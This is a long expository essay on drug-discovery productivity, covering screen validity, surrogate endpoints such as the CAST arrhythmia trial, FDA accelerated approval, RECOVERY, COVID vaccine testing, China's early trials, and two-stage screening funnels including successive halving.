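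The best-known finding of *Predictive validity in drug discovery* (Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, 2022) is that raising validity by 0.1 can help more than screening ten times as many candidates, and sometimes a hundred times as many. In one case from the table, with 10,000 candidates screened for each pass, raising the validity from 0.4 to 0.5 doubles the share of good drugs from 5% to 10%. To get the same result at a validity of 0.4, the company would have to screen about 40 times as many candidates.

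The finding does not always hold. With only 100 candidates for each pass and a validity of 0.4, screening ten times as many raises the share from 1.4% to 2.9%, while raising the validity to 0.5 increases it only to 2.3%. Scannell and Bosley claim the advantage of higher validity only for much of the range they examined, and it is greatest where companies already screen on a large scale. They repeated the analysis with other curves and got mostly similar results.

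Several weak screens in sequence are a poor replacement for one good screen. In one of their examples, a tenth of all candidates are good and each screen passes the top tenth. Finding one good drug then requires testing 14 candidates with a single screen of validity 0.9, 33 with two screens at 0.7, and 70 with three at 0.6. The candidates that pass the weaker screens are also less likely to be good than those that pass the single screen. Adding a second screen can even make the choice worse if it mostly agrees with the first and its results have little relation to those in patients. Agreement between two laboratory tests is therefore weak evidence that either is valid.

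Scientists easily overlook a difference of 0.1 in a screen's validity because it is very hard to measure. A researcher would need about 760 drugs with known clinical results for each screen to distinguish a validity of 0.6 from one of 0.5 by the usual statistical standards, if the two screens used different drugs. Only about 1,000 approved drug molecules exist across all diseases. A manager can see at once that a new machine tests ten times as many compounds, but may never learn that its results are slightly less relevant to patients.

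### Antibiotics, hepatitis C and stroke

The history of antibiotics fits the model well. Around 1930 the German scientist Gerhard Domagk tested a few hundred dyes on mice infected with streptococcus, and in 1932 found one that protected them. It led to Prontosil, the first sulfa drug. The dye had no effect on bacteria in a dish because the mouse's body first had to convert it into its active form, so a cheaper test on bacteria alone would have missed it.

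By the 1990s companies were screening for compounds that blocked single bacterial proteins. GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 such screens of up to 500,000 compounds each, and none yielded a broad-spectrum antibiotic worth testing in people. Scannell and colleagues report that 34 companies ran more than 125 screens of this kind without finding a credible candidate. The main reason is probably that a compound that blocks an isolated protein may still fail to enter a living bacterium, or the bacterium may pump it out.

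In their model, the best of 200 compounds chosen with a validity of 0.8 has roughly a one in ten chance of working in people, compared with about one in fifty for the best of ten million chosen with a validity of 0.2. These validities are only illustrations, since nobody has measured them for Domagk's mice or GlaxoSmithKline's screens. The later companies also had a harder task, because they wanted drugs that kill many kinds of bacteria. But companies found many such drugs between the 1940s and the 1960s using methods much closer to Domagk's, which weakens that explanation.

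Hepatitis C is stronger evidence, because a new test arrived suddenly. Scientists identified the virus in 1989 but could not grow it reliably in cells, so they had no good way to test drugs against it. In 1999 a German group created replicons, shortened copies of the virus's genetic material that multiply inside cultured cells. Researchers could add a gene that made the cells glow while the copying continued, then look for compounds that stopped the copying. Replicons were essential to developing all the first classes of drugs that attack the virus directly. The first of these drugs reached patients in 2011, and within a few years combinations cured most patients in about three months.

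Replicons leave out part of the virus, so they are in one sense less realistic than an infected cell. They were more useful because they gave strong, repeatable signals and kept the parts that the drugs would target. The case supports the weak form of the claim about cheap testing, although researchers also learned much about the virus during those years. Even with a good screen, the first drugs took twelve years to arrive.

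In stroke research, by contrast, animal tests misled companies for decades. A 2007 review counted 883 potential treatments that had shown some benefit in animals. Researchers had tried 97 of them in people, and only two, aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug alteplase, clearly worked. Part of the problem was that researchers treated animals much sooner than patients. In animal studies of tirilazad, they typically gave the drug ten minutes after the stroke, while patients in the failed human trials typically received it after five hours. Rats also have far less white matter in their brains than people do. Scannell and colleagues note that alteplase works in mice when given within about three hours of a stroke, and in people within about four and a half. A mouse study can therefore be informative if researchers treat the mice at a realistic time.

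### Why good screens disappear

Scannell and Bosley suggest that companies came to use worse screens over time because they stop using good ones once those have succeeded. A good screen finds good drugs, their patents expire, and the cheap copies leave little profit in looking for better ones. Tests of stomach acid in animals, for example, led to drugs that treat ulcers so well that companies have little reason to use those tests again. A poor screen finds few good drugs, so the disease remains untreated and researchers keep using the screen because they have nothing better. The average validity of the screens in use therefore falls, even if no individual screen gets worse.

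Cancer researchers have kept using some poor screens for a long time. From 1955 the US National Cancer Institute tested compounds on two types of mouse leukaemia, and in 1985 it switched to 60 lines of human cancer cells. These cells grow quickly, as do some blood cancers in patients, which double in mass every one to four days, but some colon cancers take ten weeks or more to double. The resulting drugs cured several fast-growing cancers, such as childhood leukaemia, but did much less for most people with advanced disease. So a screen can have high validity for one type of cancer and low validity for another.

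This explanation is plausible but unproven, since nobody has a record of how valid the industry's screens were in 1950 or 1980. It also cannot account for the whole decline. DiMasi and his colleagues found that about 23% of drugs first tested in people in the 1970s and early 1980s reached the market, compared with about 12% in their 2016 study. The success rate therefore roughly halved, whereas Eroom's law implies that efficiency fell roughly twentyfold between 1970 and 2010. Most of the decline must therefore come from higher spending on each candidate. Worse screens may have added to that spending if companies had to do more laboratory work to find each candidate worth testing in people. But larger trials, stricter rules and bigger research departments would have raised costs even if the screens had not got worse.

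Scannell wrote or co-wrote the 2012 paper, the 2016 model, the 2022 paper and the OECD essay, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. He also owns a consulting firm whose clients include companies that sell disease models.

### Measuring a screen's validity

A company cannot simply compare its screening scores with results in patients, because it gives patients only the candidates that scored well and never learns how many of the rejected ones would have worked. Scannell and colleagues therefore propose several indirect methods.

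The most direct way to check a screen's validity is calibration, in which researchers test the screen on drugs whose effects in people are already known, including failures. If the scores match the known results, the screen is probably valid for drugs of that kind. Calibration also shows where to set the threshold, which companies often choose without testing. It is possible only for diseases where many drugs have already reached human trials. Those drugs had to pass earlier screens, so they vary less than new candidates do, which would usually make a screen's correlation look lower than it is.

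For other diseases, the authors recommend a structured assessment. Experts judge whether the screen's biology matches the human disease, whether its dose, timing and measurements resemble those of a real trial, and whether the experiments are large enough and protected from bias. They also state which patients and treatments the screen can represent. For Alzheimer's disease, an expert might need several weeks to adapt the questions, then a week or two to assess each type of mouse or rat. Each expert should also estimate the correlation as a number with a range, such as 0.7 with a 90% chance of lying between 0.4 and 0.8, because people interpret words such as "good" differently.

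Companies can compare these estimates with the results of trials, or test the method on old projects whose outcomes the experts have not seen. Both would take effort that many companies have not made. In a review of 28 briefing documents for drugs about to enter Phase I, fewer than a third gave any reason for the choice of animal test.

The financial case for making the effort looks strong. Using a typical large company's costs, Scannell and colleagues estimate that a rise of 0.1 in the overall validity of the work before Phase I can be worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars for each drug that enters trials. But the company that pays for a better screen may not keep most of that value. Although it can patent a new molecule, competitors can learn from published trials that a target works and develop their own drugs against it. Scannell and colleagues suggest that companies working on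 the same disease share the cost of better screens.

### Whether the decline ended around 2010

Approvals have roughly doubled since about 2010. Using IQVIA's data, the European trade body EFPIA (2026) counted 258 new substances that the US regulator approved between January 2021 and February 2026, or about 50 a year. The IQVIA Institute counted 79 new substances launched somewhere in the world in 2025, and expects 70 to 80 a year over the next five years. Such counts can change. IQVIA first reported 69 launches for 2023, but its later figure was 80, according to Drug Store News.

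The OECD essay accepts that the downward trend broke around 2010 but calls the recovery modest. It cites a 2020 analysis by Ringel and colleagues, who found that the average new drug now has fewer eligible patients, partly because companies turned to rare diseases. Many rare diseases come from a fault in a single gene, which makes it easier to choose the right target and build a realistic test. A drug whose target is supported by human genetics is about twice as likely to succeed as one without that support. The recovery is therefore consistent with the idea that validity matters, although it looks smaller when measured by patients helped than by drugs approved.

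*The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) argues that the recovery may not last. It analyzes the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 trials from 2012 to 2023, estimates that a new drug costs more than $3.5 billion, and attributes the high cost to continuing failures late in development. Even this estimate suggests that efficiency is no longer falling as fast as Eroom's law describes. The 2010 estimate of $2.17 billion is about $3 billion in 2023 money, so the real cost rose by only about 15% in 13 years. If efficiency had kept halving every nine years, a new drug would have cost about $8 billion by 2023. The two estimates use different methods, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The evidence is stronger for a long pause in the decline than for a return to the efficiency of earlier decades.

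Many articles about the industry's recovery cite the consultancy Deloitte, which estimates each year what the 20 largest drug companies will earn on their research. In Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move*, the expected annual return fell from 10.1% in 2010 to 1.5% in 2019. It recovered to 7.0% by 2025, but a few GLP-1 drugs for obesity and diabetes account for the improvement. These drugs imitate a gut hormone that reduces appetite. Deloitte's *Measuring the return from pharmaceutical innovation* (2026) gives the returns with and without these drugs.

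| Year | Expected return | Without GLP-1 drugs |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4.3% | 3.4% |
| 2024 | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| 2025 | 7.0% | 2.9% |

Without obesity drugs, the average return fell in 2025. These drugs made up 25% of the companies' forecast sales, up from 1% in 2022, according to Deloitte. At least three quarters of the companies had returns below the average, so a few companies pulled it up.

Deloitte estimates that the average cost of bringing a drug from discovery to launch rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. American consumer prices rose by nearly half over those years, so the real increase was about 50%. The estimate was still $2.23 billion in 2024, as Moran (2025) reported in *Report shows increased pharma innovation despite rising R&D costs*.

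These figures need caution. Deloitte sells advice to drug companies, and its returns depend on sales forecasts for drugs still in late development. Drugs leave the calculation once they are approved, which helped push the return down to 1.2% in 2022 after the pandemic vaccines had raised it. A profitable drug may also help fewer people than a cheap one. The consultancies' accounts of trial length differ too. Deloitte says Phase III trials took 12% longer in 2024, while the IQVIA Institute, in *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics*, says the time needed to enrol patients stopped rising that year. They probably measured different companies and parts of a trial. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs*, reports that in 2025 the whole process took as long as at any time in the past decade,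 while success rates held steady.

### Drugs designed with AI

Drug companies use AI to choose targets, predict the shapes of proteins and design molecules. According to the OECD essay, AI would probably have only a modest effect on the industry's productivity in the near term. AI helps most with chemistry, which had already become much easier, and least with predicting whether a treatment will work in patients. A program that learns from poor disease models will tend to repeat their errors.

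Early results fit that view fairly well. In 2024 Jayatunga and colleagues, most of them at the Boston Consulting Group, counted the trials of molecules that companies had discovered with AI. In Phase I, 21 of 24 succeeded, or 88%, compared with 52% for the industry. In Phase II, only four of ten succeeded. With so few trials, the true rate could be from about 12% to 74%, so the result does not show an improvement on the industry's 29%. Phase I mostly tests whether the body tolerates a molecule, which depends heavily on its chemistry, while Phase II tests whether the target was the right one. The companies may also have chosen safer targets, which would raise the success rate whatever software they used.

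The most advanced of these drugs is probably zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis. Nimbus Therapeutics designed it with software from Schrödinger that calculates how tightly a molecule binds to a protein, and later sold the drug to Takeda. In December 2025 Takeda announced that the drug had met its main goals in two Phase III trials. But the software relies largely on physics, so not everyone would call it AI. Another company also already had an approved drug against the same target.

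Rentosertib is a better test of AI's ability to choose a target. Insilico Medicine used AI to select the drug's target protein and to design the molecule, which is meant to treat a disease that scars the lungs. In a Phase II trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more after twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. Each group had only 17 or 18 people. By Lehr's rule, a trial with groups of that size can reliably detect only a difference almost as large as the normal variation between patients, so a larger trial is needed to confirm the result.

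Other drugs have failed in the usual way, by not showing a clear benefit in trials. In 2023 BenevolentAI's eczema cream did not reduce itching or inflammation in Phase II. In 2025 Recursion dropped a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain because longer treatment did not confirm the promising signs in its first results. Both drugs appeared safe.

In 2026 Roland described "a tantalizing benefit" for drug programmes that use AI. IQVIA sells data and trial services to the industry. Companies that use AI may differ from others in how much money they have and which diseases they choose, so the comparison does not show that AI caused the benefit.

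Suppose the success rates that Jayatunga and colleagues found, 88% in Phase I and 40% in Phase II, applied to all new drugs, while later success rates and the cost of each trial stayed the same. The share of drugs entering trials that win approval would rise from 8% to 18%. The trial cost per approved drug would fall by only about a quarter, from $1.2 billion to $0.9 billion, because the same number of drugs would have to go through Phase III for each approval. Each successful drug would still spend about ten years in trials and review.

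## Surrogate endpoints and faster clinical trials

Researchers spend much of a drug trial waiting for patients' outcomes. To show that a cancer drug lengthens life, they must wait until enough patients have died for the treated and untreated groups to differ clearly, which takes more than a decade for some early cancers. They can save time by using a surrogate endpoint, a marker that changes sooner than the outcome patients care about and is supposed to predict it. The usual surrogates in cancer trials are response rate (the share of patients whose tumours shrink) and progression-free survival (the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies).

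Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2019) examined the trials behind 188 approved uses of cancer drugs in *Estimation of Study Time Reduction Using Surrogate End Points*. Trials that used progression-free survival saved 11 months compared with trials that measured survival, and those that used the response rate saved 19 months. These savings are useful but modest compared with the 6 to 15 years that a drug takes to develop. The saving can be much larger for cancers that kill slowly.

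### Cancers with long and short trials

*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) comes closest to a causal test of the claim that slow testing holds back design. It uses the fact that cancer trials take longer when patients usually live longer. In one trial for prostate cancer that had spread, researchers followed patients for a median of about 13 months, and the trial took three years. In another, for prostate cancer that had not spread, they followed patients for nine years, and the trial took 18 years. A private company paid for the shorter trial and the US government paid for the longer one.

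Budish and colleagues compared 201 combinations of cancer type and stage, using trials registered from 1973 to 2011, and found fewer trials where patients live longer. Researchers had run nearly 12,000 trials for patients whose cancer had spread to distant organs, about 10% of whom live five years. They had run about 6,000 for patients with localised cancer, about 70% of whom live that long. Fewer than 500 trials were for cancer prevention. A five-year survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with about 9% fewer trials.

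This could reflect a reasonable preference for quick projects, so the economists compared publicly and privately funded trials. Among publicly funded trials, the same ten-point difference was associated with 8.6% fewer trials. Among privately funded ones, the drop was about 4.4 percentage points larger. Companies have an extra reason to avoid long trials. A US patent lasts 20 years and companies usually file before testing starts, so each year of testing leaves one less year of protected sales. Managers may also be impatient, and the study could not separate these two causes. It also lacked funding information for about half of the trials.

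Blood cancers provide the most informative comparison. Doctors can tell within weeks or months whether leukaemia is in remission by examining the blood and bone marrow, and US regulators have long accepted remission as evidence that a drug works. Surrogates supported 92% of the approvals for blood cancers in the sample, compared with 53% for other cancers. If long waits were discouraging research, the shortage of trials for patients who live longer should disappear in blood cancers, and it did. Blood cancers also had 112% more trials, public and private combined, than other cancers with the same survival rate. Adjusting for the number of patients, or for the years of life they lose, reduces the difference to 60–80%.

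Budish and colleagues found more trials for blood cancers than for equally deadly solid tumours only where the surrogate saved time. When patients die soon anyway, a surrogate saves little time, and for those cancers the numbers of trials were about the same. This is good evidence against the objection that blood cancers may just be easier to study, for example because blood is easy to sample. Easier science should attract more trials for all blood cancers, including those that kill quickly. The finding doesn't exclude the possibility that slow blood cancers in particular are unusually easy to treat.

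They estimate that taking a year off the delay between invention and sale raises research investment by 7% to 23%. To see whether treatment improved too, they looked at patients' survival between 1973 and 2003. Survival rose more in blood cancers than in other cancers, again mainly where patients had lived fairly long to begin with. If survival in other cancers had improved as fast, Americans diagnosed in 2003 would have gained about 890,000 years of life, though the margin of error is very wide, from about 70,000 to 1.7 million. Still, the result supports the weak form of the claim and suggests that slow tests discourage research investment, much as costly early experiments put off investors in start-ups.

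### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

All of this assumes that the surrogate is right. The standard example of a wrong one comes from heart medicine. A heart attack often leaves scarred muscle that produces extra heartbeats, and patients with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that because extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, doctors expected a drug that stopped them to save lives. By the 1980s doctors were widely prescribing such drugs.

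The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether drugs that suppress extra heartbeats save lives. Researchers first gave the drugs to heart-attack survivors and kept only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients to continue treatment or switch to a placebo. In 1991, Echt, Liebson and colleagues published the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after following patients for an average of ten months.

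| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs had passed the surrogate test in every patient, but they more than doubled the death rate, likely because they slow the electrical signal through the heart, which can set off a fatal rhythm in damaged muscle.

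Deaths in a much smaller trial of a similar drug, lorcainide, had already been a warning. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that nine of the 48 patients on lorcainide died within six weeks, compared with one of 47 on a placebo. Among the patients whom the researchers could still examine at that point, only 8% of those on lorcainide had severe rhythm problems, against 38% of those on the placebo. The trial's investigators concluded that lorcainide was effective against abnormal rhythms, and added that they had not designed the study to measure survival.

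### Prentice's criteria

In 1989, the year the first CAST results appeared, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal definition of a valid surrogate. A trial that finds no effect on the surrogate should be a reliable sign that the drug has no effect on the true outcome, and the reverse. Statisticians usually break this down into four conditions:

1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. The treatment changes the true outcome.
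3. The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
4. Among patients with the same value of the surrogate, those who received the treatment and those who did not have the same outcomes.

In symbols, the last condition is

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

The fourth condition means that the whole effect of the treatment passes through the surrogate. Extra heartbeats met the third condition, which is ordinary correlation, but failed the fourth, because patients on the drugs died more often than expected from their heartbeats.

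Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 heart-attack survivors with frequent extra beats die within two years, compared with 40 of every 1,000 without them. If the beats cause the extra deaths, a drug that stops them will save 60 of every 1,000 patients treated. If the beats are only a sign of scarred muscle, stopping them will save nobody, because the scar is still there. And if the drug also triggers a fatal rhythm in 5% of patients, about 50 more will die. The correlation between extra beats and death among untreated patients is the same in all three cases, so a researcher can't use it to determine which one is true.

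The same example shows why fidelity has to be a correlation across candidates. A marker may predict very well which patients will die and still be useless for choosing between drugs. Researchers can measure a marker's fidelity by collecting many trials and comparing each drug's effect on the marker with its effect on survival. Prasad, Kim and colleagues reviewed 65 published correlations of this kind for cancer in 2015 and found that about half were 0.7 or lower. A correlation of 0.7 may be too low for a regulator judging a single drug, but it would be very useful to a company screening hundreds of compounds.

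Prentice's conditions are hard to apply. To check the second and fourth, researchers need a trial that measures the true outcome, the kind of trial the surrogate was meant to avoid. A marker that is valid for one drug may also fail for the next, which may have a different side effect. Surrogates tend to work best when they measure the cause of the disease. In HIV, for example, the amount of virus in the blood has reliably predicted whether a treatment will keep patients alive, and regulators have accepted it for full approval for over twenty years.

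### How often cancer drugs approved on surrogates lengthen life

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created its accelerated approval programme in 1992, in response to HIV. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint, provided it then runs a confirmatory trial. Most of these approvals have been for cancer drugs. According to FDA's *Project Confirm*, these drugs reached patients a median of 3.1 years earlier than they otherwise would have.

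*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) followed up 90 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA approved in this way between 2012 and 2020. By late 2024, trials had shown longer survival for 27 of them and no survival benefit for 30, while the effect of the other 33 on survival was still unknown. The surrogate had therefore correctly predicted longer survival for slightly less than half of the 57 uses with a known result. The FDA had converted 51 of the 90 to regular approval, but only 25 of those had evidence of longer survival.

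A drug with no proven survival benefit may still be useful. It may relieve symptoms, and if patients in the comparison group switch to it when their cancer grows, the trial can fail to show a real difference in survival. Some drugs, however, have turned out to be worse than the treatment they were compared with. In 2014 the FDA approved olaparib for a type of advanced ovarian cancer because it shrank tumours in a study of 137 patients with no comparison group. According to *Assessment of Objective Response Rate by Investigator vs. Blinded Independent Central Review*, a later trial of 266 patients found that those on olaparib did not live as long as those on chemotherapy, and the company withdrew the drug for that use.

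The benefits of early approval were also very uneven. Naci and colleagues estimate that early access gave older Americans about 76,000 extra years of life up to 2022, and that three uses of drugs for melanoma and lung cancer accounted for 68% of them. Bing's experiments showed a similar pattern, with a few ideas producing most of the gain. So approving many doubtful drugs early may be worthwhile, as long as someone quickly finds out which ones work. Medicare, the public insurance programme for people over 65, spent an extra $263,000 for each year of life gained, well above the $100,000 to $150,000 that American analysts usually consider good value. For breast cancer drugs it spent $4.5 million per year gained, partly because the ineffective drugs stayed on the market longer than the effective ones.

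### Current American rules

The law requires a surrogate for accelerated approval to be "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", a much lower standard than Prentice's. The confirmatory trial is supposed to make up for this, but companies have often been slow to finish it. Once a drug is on sale, companies have less reason to hurry, and patients have less reason to enter a trial in which they might get a placebo.

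Congress tightened the rules in a spending act for 2023. The FDA can now require that the confirmatory trial be under way before it approves the drug. Companies must report on progress about every 180 days, and the FDA can withdraw a drug more quickly if the company does not run the trial diligently. In its draft guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), the FDA said it would generally require the trial to be under way before approval. It would count a trial as under way if the company had begun enrolling patients, set a realistic completion date and was making enough progress to meet it. Drugs for some rare diseases could be exempt.

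In April 2026 the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, which assesses whether drugs are worth their price, called for better-chosen surrogates and a system for scoring the quality of trials, according to *Report Calls for More Scrutiny in FDA Drug Approvals* (Newsmax, 2026). An industry-backed research group replied that the programme was largely working as intended. Meanwhile, the FDA is accepting new surrogates. *US FDA Finally Backs Minimal Residual Disease Endpoint For Accelerated Approval* (Mishra, 2026) describes draft guidance that would let companies seek approval for drugs against myeloma, a blood cancer, by showing that very few cancer cells remain after treatment.

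These rules also don't cover many of the approvals that rest on surrogates. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports that most approvals of cancer drugs for adults over the past two decades were regular approvals that extended an existing drug to new uses based on surrogate evidence. A regular approval normally doesn't require the drugmaker to confirm the benefit afterwards.

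The FDA may also start to require fewer trials. It has traditionally wanted two successful ones. At the usual threshold, a drug that does nothing will appear to help in one trial in 40, but in both of two separate trials only once in 1,600. Since 1997 the law has allowed the agency to accept one trial with supporting evidence. In June 2026 it published draft guidance that broadens the circumstances in which one trial is enough, according to a law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness* (2026). Another firm's analysis, Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026), notes that the draft does not make a single trial the default.

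### RECOVERY

Sometimes researchers can measure the real outcome quickly if they keep the trial simple. One example is RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19. It enrolled its first patient on 19 March 2020, nine days after its leaders drafted the plan. Doctors entered a few details on a web page, which randomly assigned the patient to one of several drugs or to usual care. They filled in one more short form when the patient left hospital, died or reached 28 days, and the researchers took much of the remaining information from national health records. Because the forms were short, 176 hospitals could take part while they were overwhelmed with patients.

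On 16 June, less than three months after the first patient joined, the researchers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used for decades, reduced deaths. Within 28 days, 482 of the 2,104 patients on the drug had died (22.9%), compared with 1,110 of the 4,321 on usual care (25.7%). The benefit depended on how ill the patient was.

| Patient's condition at the start | Deaths with dexamethasone | Deaths with usual care |
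|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| On oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| Neither | 17.8% | 14.0% |

The higher death rate in the last row could easily be due to chance, but it gave doctors no reason to use the drug for milder cases. Before the trial, experts disagreed about steroids because these drugs calm the inflammation that damages the lungs but also weaken the body's defence against the virus. Only a large trial could settle the question, since by Lehr's rule, detecting a fall in deaths from 25.7% to 22.9% takes roughly 3,750 patients in each group. Many other COVID-19 trials enrolled a hundred patients or fewer.

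RECOVERY also tested hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that had stopped the virus in laboratory cells. Of the patients who received it, 27.0% died, compared with 25.0% of those on usual care, so the drug's effect in cells was a poor surrogate for its effect on survival.

Advocates of simpler trials commonly put RECOVERY's cost at about $500 per patient. Moore, Heyward and colleagues (2020) estimated a median of about $41,000 per patient for the main trials behind new drugs that the FDA approved from 2015 to 2017. At those rates, studying the 6,425 patients in RECOVERY's dexamethasone comparison would cost about $3 million and $260 million respectively. These figures overstate RECOVERY's advantage, because existing hospital staff did much of the work and a trial of a new drug needs far more safety checks than one of an old steroid. Even a tenfold difference would be large, though. RECOVERY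 was also fast partly because COVID-19 killed a quarter of these patients within a month. Simpler paperwork would not shorten the wait for outcomes in a slowly progressing disease such as Alzheimer's.

### The COVID-19 vaccines

Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020. Two days later the American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled the design of their vaccine, and testing it took the next eleven months. They could design it so quickly because researchers had spent years working out how to make cells produce a stable copy of a coronavirus's spike protein.

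| Date in 2020 | Stage of Moderna's vaccine |
|---|---|
| 13 January | Design complete |
| 16 March | First volunteer injected |
| 27 July | Phase III begins |
| 30 November | Final result on effectiveness |
| 18 December | US authorisation |

The vaccine took two days to design and eleven months to test. Eleven months was still unusually fast for testing. Governments paid in advance, so companies could prepare each phase before the last had finished and manufacture doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked.

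The Phase III trial measured actual illness. Half of its roughly 30,000 volunteers received the vaccine and half a placebo, and the researchers waited for people to fall ill. The placebo group had 185 cases and the vaccine group had 11, so the vaccine prevented 1 − 11/185, or 94%, of cases. The length of such a trial depends on how common the disease is. About 1.2% of the placebo group became ill within a few months. If the virus had been ten times rarer, the researchers would have needed ten times as many volunteers or about ten times as long.

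Once these trials had shown that the vaccines worked, regulators accepted antibody levels in the blood as a surrogate endpoint for later versions against new variants. In 2022 the FDA authorised updated boosters two months after telling companies which variants to include, before human trials of those exact boosters had produced results.

### China's early trials

China has shortened a different stage, the wait before a new drug first reaches patients. A Chinese hospital can run a small trial of an experimental treatment with the approval of its own ethics committee, without waiting for the national regulator. In the United States, a company must first apply to the FDA. The agency has only 30 days to object, but the animal tests and manufacturing records for the application can take a year or more. China also cut its review of trials that need national permission to 60 working days in 2018,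 and to 30 for some innovative drugs in 2025.

In 2016, for example, the Chinese company Legend Biotech used a trial of this kind to begin testing a myeloma treatment made from patients' own immune cells. By June 2017 it could report that 33 of its first 35 patients were in remission, and that December the American company Johnson & Johnson paid $350 million for a share of the rights. Such an early trial is a cheap test, and its validity is unusually high because it uses patients at a stage when other companies would still be using mice.

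China's drug industry has grown very fast since the country began reforming its drug rules in 2015. Bloomberg calculated in 2025 that more than 1,250 new Chinese drugs had entered development in 2024, up from about 160 in 2015. The figure for the United States in 2024 was 1,440. In January 2026 China's regulator said that it had approved 76 innovative drugs in 2025, up from 48, and that Chinese companies had signed more than 150 deals to license drugs abroad, worth over $130 billion. Most of that money depends on the drugs' later success, so the companies may never receive much of it.

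It is hard to say how much of this growth is due to faster trials. In the same years, China also gained investment, experienced scientists returning from abroad and many cheap laboratories, and its large hospitals can recruit patients quickly under any rules. Many of its drugs are improved versions of ones that act on a known target, which makes them more likely to succeed. American officials evidently think speed matters. The plan they announced in June 2026 includes a pilot scheme to shorten the start-up of first trials in people, according to Mondaq.

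A quick first trial does not shorten the later ones. Legend's treatment received American approval in February 2022, more than four years after the licensing deal, and no trial showed that it helped patients live longer until 2024.

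## Combining cheap and expensive tests

Drug companies screen thousands of compounds before they try a few in patients, and carmakers simulate thousands of crashes before they crash a real car. Both must decide how to split their budgets between the cheap test and the expensive one. The simplest plan is a funnel, in which every candidate gets the cheap test and only the best go on to the expensive one. Statisticians and AI researchers have developed more elaborate plans that use each result to choose the next test. All of these plans rely on a surrogate, a cheap stand-in for the expensive test, and an extensive search can select the candidates whose surrogate results most overstate their real performance.

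### A two-stage funnel

Suppose a team has $1 million. An expensive test costs $10,000 and measures quality perfectly, while a cheap one costs $100 and has a fidelity of 0.5. If quality follows a normal curve, the best-of-n formula extends to two stages. The gains are in standard deviations above an average candidate.

| Cheap tests | Expensive tests | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2.5 |
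| 2,000 | 80 | 3.2 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 3.3 |
| 9,000 | 10 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 1.9 |

With an even split, the 50 candidates that pass average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean on the cheap test, so their true quality averages half of that, or 1.33. Their true quality still varies widely, with a spread of 0.88. Picking the best of them with the expensive test therefore adds 2.25 × 0.88, or 1.98. Matching the combined gain with expensive tests alone would take about 1,300 of them and cost $13 million. The exact split matters little, since spending anywhere from a fifth to two thirds of the budget on cheap tests comes within 0.1 of the best result.

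Whether the first screen is worth running depends on its price as well as its fidelity. At $100 a test, even a screen with a fidelity of 0.2 would raise the gain from 2.5 to about 2.8. If the cheap test cost $5,000 and had a fidelity of 0.5, the best split would gain about 2.5, so the team would do about as well without the screen.

When the screen rejects a good candidate, the error is permanent, because nobody looks at the rejected candidates again. In the example with an even split, the best of the 5,000 candidates has only about a 29% chance of reaching the expensive test. Passing 200 candidates instead of 50 would raise that to about 54% but cost another $1.5 million. The team can also give the expensive test to a few randomly chosen rejects to see how often the screen is wrong, although this will reveal little if good candidates are rare.

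### Successive halving

AI researchers use successive halving, a funnel with many stages, to choose the settings for training a neural network, such as how much the network changes at each step. Full training is the expensive test, and brief training is the cheap one. In the original version, the researcher trains all the candidates briefly, drops the worse half, trains the rest for longer, and repeats this until one is left. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) gives an example that keeps the best third each time and measures training in passes through the training data.

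| Round | Candidates | Units each | Cost of round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The five rounds use 405 units, while fully training all 81 candidates would use 81 × 81, or 6,561. If each round continues the training from the previous one instead of starting again, the total falls to 297. Without the early rounds, 405 units would be enough to fully train only five candidates.

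The method assumes that candidates' early ranking predicts their final ranking. This assumption fails when their learning curves cross. For example, if one network's error after t passes is 12 + 18/t per cent and another's is 8 + 40/t per cent, the first has the lower error through the fifth pass and the second has the lower error from the sixth.

| Passes | Fast learner's error | Slow learner's error |
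|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 48% |
| 3 | 18% | 21% |
| 9 | 14% | 12% |
| 81 | 12% | 8% |

The slow learner ends up much better, but successive halving would probably drop it in the first or second round. Li and colleagues explain that two networks can be compared safely only once each network's error is within half the gap between their final errors of its own final value. That takes more training when the errors settle slowly or the final errors are close together, and researchers usually know neither in advance.

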